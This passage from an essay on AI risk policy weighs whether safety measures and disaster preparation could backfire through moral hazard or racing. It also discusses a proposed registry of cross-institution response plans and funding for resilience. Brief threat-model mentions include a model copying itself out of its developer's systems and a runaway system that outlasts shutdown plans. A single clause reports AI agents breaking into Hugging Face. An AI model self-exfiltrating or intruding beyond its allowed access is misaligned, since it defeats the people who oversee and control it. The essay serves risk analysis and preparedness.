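The evidence from these fields is weakest for the kind of response work Mengesha favours. The high ratios come mainly from flood control and building codes. Evidence on training, emergency plans and national preparedness is missing or mixed, so a funder would need separate evidence before expecting similar returns from a centre for responding to AI incidents.

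## Can planning for failure, or postponing it, make the outcome worse?

Protection against a danger that people create may change how those people behave. A safety measure might let an AI company keep building until a failure does far more damage than an earlier one would have, and a good backup plan might make governments or companies less careful. Either effect could make a seemingly useful measure harmful.

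### The climber and the chalk

In *AI safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that some safety measures may increase existential risk. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk. The chalk can't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first. The onlooker should refuse, because with the chalk she may die instead of just breaking a few bones.

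They apply this reasoning to AI with four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain. They count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

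If all four premises are true, people should not take the safety measures. The second and third premises concern expectations, so a few lucky exceptions do not refute them. The climber might land on a pillow, but a higher fall is still worse on average. The argument doesn't apply to most safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, because anyone who finds its conclusion repugnant has to say which premise is false.

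### When failure is not certain

Let D₁ be the harm from an early failure and D₂ the greater harm if a safety measure postpones it. If failure is certain either way, the measure adds D₂ − D₁ to the harm. Now suppose the measure might prevent the failure for good, so that the chance of ever failing is q. The expected harm with the measure is q·D₂, and the measure makes things worse if

q > D₁/D₂

Suppose a measure postpones a failure that would kill 10,000 people now but 100,000 later. If the later failure is certain, 90,000 more people die because of the measure. If the measure also cuts the chance of the later failure to 10%, it makes no difference to the expected number of deaths, and at 5% it saves 5,000 lives on average. But if the later failure would kill all eight billion people, the measure has to cut its chance below one in 800,000 to save lives on average.

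That last figure seems to rule out almost any safety measure, but it assumes that an early failure would end the danger. If people repaired the system and went on building, they would face the larger failure as well. Let r be the chance that an early failure leads people to remove the danger for good, and suppose that otherwise the larger failure follows. Expected harm without the measure is then D₁ + (1 − r)·D₂, so the measure makes things worse only if

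q > D₁/D₂ + 1 − r

When the later failure is vastly larger, D₁/D₂ is close to zero and the condition becomes r > 1 − q. The safety measure then makes the outcome worse if the small disaster is more likely than the measure to prevent the large one. Suppose the measure has a 20% chance of preventing extinction. If a small disaster would have a 10% chance of preventing it, the measure lowers the chance of extinction from 90% to 80%. If a small disaster would have a 30% chance, the measure raises the chance of extinction from 70% to 80%.

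Nobody has measured r. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that people who hope for a ban on more powerful AI should use accidents to win one, while people who rely on oversight should try hard to prevent accidents. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that smaller disasters would not slow a race in which the winner still takes everything. People may also become cautious without a disaster. No AI failure had killed 10,000 people when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe his call and how other company leaders soon supported it.

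### Optimism and the wider view

One reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call optimism, denies that failure is certain. Making failures rarer is not enough, because that only postpones the first one. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. They see three obstacles to this:

- **Bottlenecks.** Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can be.
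- **Precision.** Safety is like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas damage needs no aim.
- **Fluctuation.** AI might strengthen safety and danger equally on average, but danger needs to pull ahead only once, and the later it does, the worse the disaster.

These obstacles make perfect safety hard to achieve, but they make failure certain only if people keep running the risk, and people could instead stop making AI more powerful. A reader's comment on the paper objects that Yudkowsky and others mainly propose a pause or halt, which is nothing like chalk. A halt keeps the climber where she is, so the third premise is false for it. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. The argument therefore counts against prevention that lets companies keep building more powerful systems, and may favour prevention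 that stops them.

Cappelen and colleagues use the term "holism" for another group of replies, which look beyond the first failure. In one version, a worse first failure teaches people more, as a broken ankle teaches a climber more than a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. But this answer leaves out how often the climber falls. A climber who falls once from 20 feet has climbed as far as one who falls twice from 10 feet. If harm is proportional to height, both suffer the same total harm, so chalk increases the harm per foot climbed only if harm rises faster than height. That may well be true of AI, but they would need to add it as a premise.

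A second version is that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. One reply is that the possible long-term harms are just as speculative as the benefits, so counting on the benefits to be larger is a gamble.

In the third version, the worst disaster will happen whatever people do, so they should at least prevent the smaller ones before it. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but it also saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues reply that with AI the later disasters are not certain, and that a small one might prompt people to prevent them. In the example, losing the village would save lives on average if it cut the chance of the attack on the town by more than one in 15. They accept that such cases require weighing all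 the consequences, so the size of the first failure is not enough to decide whether to prevent it.

### Nets and handles

Cappelen and colleagues also consider mitigation, a form of response and resilience that accepts that failure will come and tries to reduce the harm. They don't object to it in ordinary cases, such as developing an antiviral for someone an AI system is about to infect. But for the worst disasters, they think mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention, and that damage is harder to undo than to avoid. Cancelling the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond, for example, takes much finer control than throwing the stone.

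The comparison suits attempts to repair damage. A circuit breaker that disconnects failing systems repairs nothing, but it can keep the damage from spreading. Mitigation doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose that it removes a share m of the harm from any failure, but also delays failure until the harm would otherwise be k times as great. The expected harm still falls if

k(1 − m) < 1

Preparation that halves the harm from any failure is worth having unless it leads to a failure that, without preparation, would be more than twice as harmful as the one that would otherwise have happened.

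Cappelen and colleagues also worry that mitigation could make the date of failure less predictable. If harm grows as the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm, while a failure equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. The arithmetic is right, but they do not explain why mitigation would spread out the dates.

They are more favourable to measures that both prevent and mitigate failure. Handles fixed to the rock would make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did, so climbing with them could be a great idea even if she went higher. A system for reporting AI incidents might work the same way, if companies used the reports to correct their designs as well as to contain failures.

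### Solving only the visible problems

In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Wei Dai (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that failure is certain. Some safety problems are obvious to company leaders and governments, who are unlikely to allow deployment until someone solves them. Others are hard to see or understand. Solving the obvious problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones, so the work can have negative expected value. Dai thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

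Several readers doubted that leaders wait for solutions before deploying their systems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after a scandal in which the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy regardless, solving a visible problem makes the systems safer without speeding up deployment. Dai also credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the reply that work on current models may build the skills people need for the harder problems.

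The argument could also apply to preparation. If the lack of an emergency plan is the last thing delaying a dangerous system, writing the plan might lead a company to release the system sooner.

### An estimate from the Cold War

A backup plan can also cause moral hazard, in which people take more risk because they expect milder consequences. In their comparison of food work with AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues considered whether plans for feeding people after a nuclear war would make war more likely or more destructive. They doubted that leaders deciding whether to launch would think much about starvation in countries outside the war. But they thought a food plan might lead governments to keep larger arsenals.

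Denkenberger and colleagues base their estimate of moral hazard on the 1980s, when research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war from hundreds of millions to billions, roughly a tenfold increase. Arsenals shrank by about 20% while the Cold War continued. The weapons removed would have hit less populated targets, so they estimate that potential damage fell by about 10%. Dividing 10% by an increase of roughly 1,000% gives an elasticity of 0.01, so a 1% change in the perceived consequences changes the potential damage by 0.01%. They infer that moral hazard would reduce the effectiveness of food work by about 1%.

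Their survey model uses an average of 4% instead of this figure, to allow for uncertainty about the calculation. Their expert model uses an average of 0.4%, because the Soviet Union's bankruptcy may explain part of the fall in arsenals. For 10% food shortfalls, the averages are 2% and 0.04% respectively, because moral hazard would apply less to causes such as extreme weather and volcanic eruptions.

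This evidence is weak because it comes from one episode and the calculation attributes the whole fall in arsenals to fear of nuclear winter. The support for that link is Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that studies of nuclear winter were one reason for the cuts. The calculation also concerns the size of arsenals, not leaders' willingness to risk a war.

The arithmetic is also a problem, because simple percentages are misleading for such large changes. A tenfold rise is an increase of 900%, but the tenfold fall that reverses it is a decrease of only 90%. On a logarithmic scale the two changes are equal and opposite, and the elasticity is about 0.046. With that elasticity, if a food plan completely reversed the fear of nuclear winter and arsenals returned to their old size, the potential damage would rise by 11%. An elasticity of 0.01 applied to a 90% fall gives a rise of only about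 1%.

### How much moral hazard would cancel the gain?

In the formula p = c·g·e, suppose that preparation cuts e by a fraction b, but that people become less careful and c rises by a fraction m. The existential risk becomes

(1 + m)(1 − b)·p

It is back where it started when m = b/(1 − b).

| Cut in e from preparation | Rise in c that would cancel it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
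| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

In the two food models, preparation removes 20% to 30% of the long-term loss from a nuclear war. If moral hazard increased the expected loss by 11%, preparation would still reduce the loss by 11% to 22% overall. A much smaller increase would cancel the benefit of a refuge that lowered e by only 1%.

Preparation can also reduce existential risk while making survivable catastrophes more common. If it cuts the chance that a catastrophe becomes existential (e) by 30% but raises the chance that one starts (c) by 20%, existential risk falls by 16%. A funder who cares about deaths in all catastrophes might still reject the plan.

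People respond to the protection they think they have, so a plan is especially dangerous when they overestimate how much it protects them. Suppose a refuge programme lowers e by 2%, but governments believe it halves e. With an elasticity of 0.046, c rises by about 3%, which more than cancels the real benefit. If governments knew the true figure, c would rise by less than a tenth of 1%. When people judge the protection correctly, moral hazard outweighs the benefit only if the elasticity is greater than one.

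### Drivers and the climate

Road safety provides some direct evidence of moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. The evidence on safety equipment is more mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by taking more risks, and that this cancelled its benefit. But in 2003 Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced road deaths overall, with no significant evidence that it encouraged careless driving. The findings may differ because insurance passes the cost of a crash to someone else, while a driver wearing a seat belt still bears much of it.

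One worry in climate policy is that geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, will weaken efforts to cut emissions. In the economic model of *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), if everyone is sure that geoengineering will continue, the carbon tax falls, as does research on clean energy and on removing carbon from the air. If geoengineering might stop suddenly, society has a stronger reason to remove carbon, and research on removal eventually rises. But under the model's main assumptions, geoengineering holds this research down until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with about 430 today. A backup may therefore weaken caution less if people know it is unreliable, but the correction can come very late.

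Researchers disagree about whether work on geoengineering weakens or strengthens efforts to cut emissions. In *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009), a group of experts judged the link between geoengineering research and emissions policy too complex to determine its direction. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) cites work arguing that risky geoengineering could make an ambitious agreement on emissions more likely. In a 2016 experiment with more than 650 people, Christine Merk and two colleagues found that participants who had learned about solar geoengineering did more to offset emissions than others. The results suggested that they saw geoengineering as a threat. But the experiment measured individual choices, and governments negotiating a carbon tax may behave differently.

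### Racing when disaster seems less likely

Competition could make moral hazard much larger than the Cold War estimate suggests. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop a technology while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g. The threshold represents progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits.

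Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and λ the rate of disaster above the threshold, which is constant in the simplest case. The firms' behaviour depends on two cut-offs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race, and no equilibrium keeps two equal firms at the threshold for good.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can stay at the threshold, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.
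- Between these values, either outcome is possible.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If preparation lowers λ from 1.2 to 0.4, two equal firms that had stayed at the threshold, where there is no risk, would race beyond it. Preparation would make each unsafe moment less dangerous but increase the total risk.

The result depends on whom the preparation protects. A food store that saved survivors after both firms had disappeared would not lower λ, because λ measures only the danger to the firms' profits. Preparation could also encourage restraint if it made the safety threshold rise faster. With λ still at 0.4, increasing g from 0.5 to 0.85 lowers the upper cut-off to 0.3, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern when a firm that stops cannot restart. If the risk is low relative to profits, each firm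 continues regardless of what its rival does, but if the risk is high, each prefers to stop as long as the other stops too.

Tan's model implies that competitors may have little caution to lose if a catastrophe is made milder. A catastrophe would harm both equally, whichever of them caused it, so a competitor deciding whether to go first or wait faces the same harm either way. Fear of that harm therefore does not hold either competitor back, and reducing it would not encourage them to go first. This conclusion assumes a race already under way, in which waiting simply lets the rival go ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, one firm's restraint can lead the other to slow down, so fear of disaster still affects firms' choices.

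The experimental evidence is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game where unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps per round and safe development moved them one. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum was 60% or 90%. They chose it more often after their opponent had, and players who were behind tended to choose it more than those ahead. This suggests that softening a severe penalty may not make competitors much more reckless. But the setbacks affected one player at a time, so the game did not test how people respond to a shared catastrophe.

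### Preparation that makes people more careful

Planning for a disaster can draw attention to it. A planner has to tell a country's leaders what a nuclear winter would do to explain why they need foods that grow without sunlight. If Denkenberger and colleagues are right that this knowledge helped to shrink arsenals in the 1980s, a food programme could have the same effect, offsetting some or all of the moral hazard they subtract from its estimated benefit. Preparation can also make drastic action politically possible. For example, leaders may be more willing to order a shutdown if food and medicine supplies are secure.

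Emergency exercises could increase or reduce caution, depending on what they test. If an exercise shows that a company cannot shut down its own system, it makes a hidden problem visible, as Dai recommends, and gives the company's leaders a reason to delay release. An exercise that covers only easy failures may give them unwarranted confidence.

Moral hazard is also easier to limit when the people who rely on a backup are penalized for using it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) discusses software that automatically reverses AI agents' mistakes. Developers may let agents guess and fail more often if someone else pays for the repairs. The paper proposes lowering an agent's reputation score whenever its mistake triggers a repair. A government could similarly charge an AI company for each emergency response its systems made necessary, though a fine would be useless after an existential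 catastrophe.

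## Is preparation for AI failures neglected enough to deserve the next dollar?

The first money spent on a problem usually achieves more than later money, and advocates of preparing for AI failures argue that hardly anyone is funding that preparation. Mengesha makes a detailed case for one kind, the ability of AI companies, governments and infrastructure operators to act together in a crisis. He shows that there is a gap, but does not show how much risk each dollar spent on filling it would remove.

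### Plans that stop at the company door

The safety policies of leading AI companies contain triggers that tighten each company's own rules. For example, Anthropic moves a model to a higher "AI Safety Level", and OpenAI classes a model's risk as "High" or "Critical". The policies name the people who decide and commit the company to holding back a model that lacks the required safeguards. Mengesha credits them for this but points out that each policy covers one company and treats each type of hazard separately. He describes cases for which no company's policy sets out who should respond or how, such as a cyberattack that undermines safety procedures in biological laboratories, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself any further.

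Sensible plans can fail in combination. Suppose an AI company plans to ask its cloud provider to shut down a runaway system, the provider plans to wait for a government order, and the government plans to wait until the company confirms that the system is out of control. The system would keep running while they waited for each other. Something milder happened in New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

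Mengesha thinks companies neglect this kind of coordination because it is a public good. Everyone shares the benefit, but the cost falls on whoever slows development, restricts a product or keeps staff on standby. If a standby team costs a company $5 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm, only $1 million of which would have fallen on the company, society gains $45 million but the company loses $4 million. Companies also have a reason to stay vague, since publishing a trigger limits their freedom and weakens them in negotiations with regulators and rivals.

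But prevention is partly a public good too. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the company that caused it, so companies have too little incentive to prevent one. The argument favours preparation only if companies keep a smaller share of the benefits from preparation than from prevention. That is plausible, because customers will pay for a reliable model and are unlikely to pay for an emergency plan, but Mengesha does not make the comparison.

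### Learning without a disaster

Mengesha wants institutions to minimise failures, learn as much as possible from those that happen, and learn even when none do. He thinks current policies address only the first aim.

Sharing lessons can prevent many failures. Suppose ten companies use the same faulty test set-up. The fault causes ten failures if each company learns only from its own mistakes, but only one if the first company to fail publishes what went wrong and the others act on it. Avoiding the other nine failures counts as prevention, even though advocates would describe the institution that shares the lessons as part of resilience.

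Other fields have standing systems for sharing such information. The International Atomic Energy Agency classifies nuclear incidents on a standard scale, so that people in different countries need not argue about terms during an emergency. The International Health Regulations oblige governments to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the owners and operators of each critical industry. These systems developed over decades of practice. Mengesha doubts that AI governance can develop the same way, because AI failures may become too severe and unfold too quickly for people to learn by trial and error.

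Some systems for learning from AI failures already exist. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the European Union's AI code of practice, which commits them to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that it was too early to assess the effect on resilience. Any new institution should therefore be judged only on what it would add to this reporting.

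### The registry

Mengesha's proposal is a Scenario Response Registry, which would collect plans before a crisis. It would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with rotating members chooses a set of scenarios and specifies the harm each might cause.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans. Each plan gives the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it.
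3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes. It could keep the plans themselves confidential.
4. The participants rehearse, and the panel uses what they learn from exercises and real incidents to update the scenarios.

The registry would expose the circular wait between the company, the provider and the government. To encourage honest filings, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. He thinks a useful first version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, and that one country or a few companies could start it without a global agreement.

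He also lists ways it could fail. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, and companies or officials might influence the choice for their own ends. Participants might mistake a filed plan for real preparation, or promise actions they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Exercises would reveal some of these problems, but it is hard to check whether the panel has chosen the right scenarios if nothing like them has ever happened.

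### What the threshold experiments support

Mengesha supports his argument with experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg on climate tipping points. In these games, players pay into a common fund, and everyone loses money if the total falls short of a threshold. When players are very uncertain where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even though the players understand the stakes and would all prefer to cooperate.

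A simplified game shows why. Ten players can each pay up to 10 units into a fund, and each loses 15 if the total falls short of a threshold. If everyone knows that the threshold is 50 and each player pays 5, a player who backs out saves 5 units but loses 15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Each unit paid lowers the chance of falling short by one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the player and 1.5 to the group. Each player therefore does best by paying nothing, even though the group does best if everyone pays the full 10 units.

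Mengesha attributes the collapse to uncertainty about what other people will do, which a registry could reduce. In the simplified game, however, a player who knew exactly what the other nine would pay would still pay nothing, because the problem is uncertainty about the threshold. Better tests of what AI systems can do might reduce that uncertainty, and such tests count mostly as prevention. The bonds are a more promising part of the proposal, because a player who lost more than 0.85 units for every unit withheld would do better to pay.

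### No cost and no effect size

Mengesha calls the exchange of plans the cheapest form of coordination capacity available, but he does not estimate what a registry would cost or how much it would reduce any risk. He also argues that additional effort has its highest marginal payoff in this area, but he does not measure that payoff or offer a model for comparing a registry with more prevention.

By a rough calculation, he would need to show that a registry costing $10 million would remove about 0.03%, or one part in 3,000, of the existential risk from AI to match AI safety research per dollar. This uses the average inputs of Denkenberger and colleagues' comparison of food work and AI safety, which imply that $6 million of safety research removes about 0.02% of that risk. If response could work against only a quarter of the risk, because the rest came from systems too capable to contain, the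 registry would have to remove about 0.13% of that quarter.

A registry could easily beat this benchmark if it led to one well-timed shutdown, but it would achieve nothing if it were full of empty promises. The benchmark is also very uncertain, since Denkenberger and colleagues' estimate of the effect of doubling AI safety work has a hundredfold range.

### Neglected, but also untested

Bernardi and colleagues also consider preparation neglected. They argue that controlling which AI systems exist, and who can use them, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Kapoor and colleagues, who consider resilience the most neglected defence, likewise expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want defences that do not depend on every model being well behaved. Their new non-profit research organisation, STABL, will study how to improve resilience.

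Gruetzemacher finds that discussion of AI safety has focused almost entirely on prevention and alignment. He calls resilience "highly tractable", but considers slowing AI development politically contentious and a technical solution to alignment uncertain. Founders Pledge also expects resilience to be more tractable than prevention, because competition makes it harder to stop companies deploying dangerous systems, while crisis planners can build on existing methods. These are good reasons to think that people know how to start preparing, but they do not show that the preparations would reduce the risk.

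The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little research on whether resilience measures work against harms from AI, and notes that many are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation. Some could backfire, since a tool that helps defenders find flaws in software may help attackers find them too. In biology, one study cited in the report suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

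Researchers are also still working out how to measure a society's resilience. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi and colleagues propose indicators of how exposed a society is, how well it could cope with a shock and how well it is adapting over the longer term. Examples include stocks of medicines and the speed at which organisations install security updates. When they applied the method to Australia, they had no standard for how much resilience is enough. Many of their data came from international rankings, which compare countries with each other rather than with the danger they face. For biological risks they used the Global Health Security Index, whose weaknesses Covid-19 exposed. Even an accurate score would measure only present resilience, while the return on another dollar depends on how much it would raise resilience and how much harm that would avoid.

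Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapt the method to companies that deploy AI agents. Such a company makes society more vulnerable when essential services come to depend on its products. It can also make society more resilient, for instance by giving customers tools to notice failures quickly and helping them respond. Simons and colleagues warn that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword that shifts responsibility from AI companies to the people who have to live with their products. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year.

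### Counting the money

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes known spending on resilience as small compared with investment in AI, which included $33.9 billion of private money for generative AI in 2024. This comparison does not show that preparation is neglected relative to prevention, because money for building AI counts as neither.

The table lists the main sums funders have announced. Most of the figures come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The $1 billion commitment comes from OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, and the last grant from Founders Pledge.

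| Funder | Sum | Purpose | Main layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, for several causes | Includes technical work on AI resilience | Mixed |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Cybersecurity tools, training and support for essential services | Prevention and response |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects, economic opportunity | Mostly outside the three layers |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact | Outside the three layers |
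| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Small grants for protecting societal systems | Mixed |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Includes labelling AI-generated media and public education | Mostly prevention |
| Founders Pledge | $156,770 | Research on how the US government detects and responds to AI threats | Response |

Only part of the $25 billion appears to be for societal resilience, although Woollaston presents all of it that way. The OpenAI Foundation lists AI resilience as one of its three initial programmes, and another is for life sciences and curing diseases. The $1 billion consists partly of subsidised access to OpenAI's own products, so it may cost the company much less in cash. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) links the announcement to the criticism OpenAI faced after its agents broke into Hugging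 Face. The smallest item is the only one clearly meant for the kind of crisis response Mengesha describes.

Spending not labelled "AI resilience" can also help prepare for AI failures. Fixing a software flaw stops both human and AI attackers from exploiting it, and hospitals can use the same medicines whether or not AI helped to design a pathogen. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how the company is giving approved developers and American government partners access to a specialised biology model for work that includes preparing for pandemics. General budgets for health and information security are far larger. American health-security spending was expected to reach almost $13 billion in 2017, and the research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on information security would reach $213 billion in 2025.

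Spending on prevention is harder to add up. A company's safety researchers share a budget and computers with the rest of its research staff, and much of their work, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, also improves the product.

The answer therefore depends on which spending counts as preparation. In an invented example, the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing AI catastrophes and $10 million on coordinating the response to them, so prevention gets 100 times as much as preparation. If OpenAI's $1 billion counts as preparation and lasts five years, it adds $200 million a year, and the ratio falls to about five. If 1% of the world's spending on information security also counts, it adds another $2.1 billion, and preparation gets more than twice as much as prevention. A fair count would be more complicated, because much of that security spending prevents attacks from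 succeeding.

The broad count is the right one for a donor considering ordinary network security, and it suggests that another dollar will make little difference. The narrow count is more relevant to Mengesha's proposal, because a well-protected network does not help a regulator and a cloud provider agree on who will order a shutdown. Coordination between institutions looks neglected, but preparation as a whole may not be.

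### What more prevention would buy

A measure that cannot work is a bad investment, even if it is completely neglected. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar achieves k/R, where R is the money already spent and k measures how much the work responds to money. If nothing could stop a superintelligence that had escaped control, k would be zero for preparing to respond to one, no matter how small R was. People who expect most of the risk to come from such systems therefore have good reason to put more money into prevention, even if it already receives far more than preparation does.

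They want time as well as money. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that prevention could keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The main purpose, according to the announcement as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident had prompted the delay.

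*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives one of the few numerical estimates of what such a step achieves. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

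The group expects more from waiting periods, in which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid AI progress, the forecasting model predicts that AI would become able to fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei has proposed as a legal requirement, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months, assuming the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. These predicted delays are all medians of very wide ranges.

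A delay reduces risk only if people use the time well. Suppose an extra year of safety work would cut the existential risk from AI by a tenth, with each day contributing equally. Three days would cut it by about 0.08%, and two months by about 1.7%. These figures leave out the direct benefits of better security and alignment in Anthropic's next model, which were the point of the six-week delay. A delay also helps preparation, since governments could use the same two months to rehearse.

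Lifland wants much more prevention than this. He thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and that the United States is not far enough ahead of China to slow down for that long on its own. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. For both of them, the most valuable extra effort may be political, because a law or treaty that slowed every company could achieve more than a large research grant.

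AI might also make technical prevention cheaper by doing part of the research, but Lifland calls AI companies' plans to speed up safety research this way "nebulous". Even taking those plans into account, he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system.

Cheaper research does not necessarily raise the value of the next dollar. If returns are logarithmic, so that R dollars of research produce a benefit of k·log(R), and AI makes every dollar ten times as productive, the total benefit rises by k·log(10) to k·log(10R). The marginal return is still k/R, because researchers finish the easy work sooner and the next dollar goes to harder problems. AI would raise the marginal return only if it raised k, for example by making progress on problems where no amount of spending on human researchers had helped.

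### Companies, governments and donors

Only an AI company can delay its own training run or decide how well to guard its model weights. The main risk of waiting is falling behind competitors, and Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Writing an if-then plan takes very little effort by comparison, so a company can do it without giving up any prevention. It may still prefer not to, because a published plan would limit its later choices. Companies that deploy other developers' models have no training run to delay, but they can limit what their agents may do, monitor them and help customers shut them down.

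For governments, political attention may matter more than money. They can require companies to take part in a registry, and they could add AI scenarios to the exercises their emergency services and industry agencies already run. They can also require more prevention. Amodei has proposed mandatory risk assessments, public disclosure of serious incidents, and independent evaluators with nearly the same access as a company's employees. Lifland supports all three. Disclosure would help with both prevention and response, so it is a good first step for a government that has not decided between them.

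Donors cannot order a shutdown or pass a law, and they have to consider what others would fund without them. A $1 million gift would add 0.1% to OpenAI's cybersecurity commitment, but it is more than six times the Founders Pledge grant for research on government responses. If the OpenAI Foundation would have funded the same project anyway, the gift only frees the foundation's money for something else. Independent donors are most useful where company money would create a conflict of interest, as with Mengesha's registry, whose reviewers would have to tell AI companies when their plans were inadequate.
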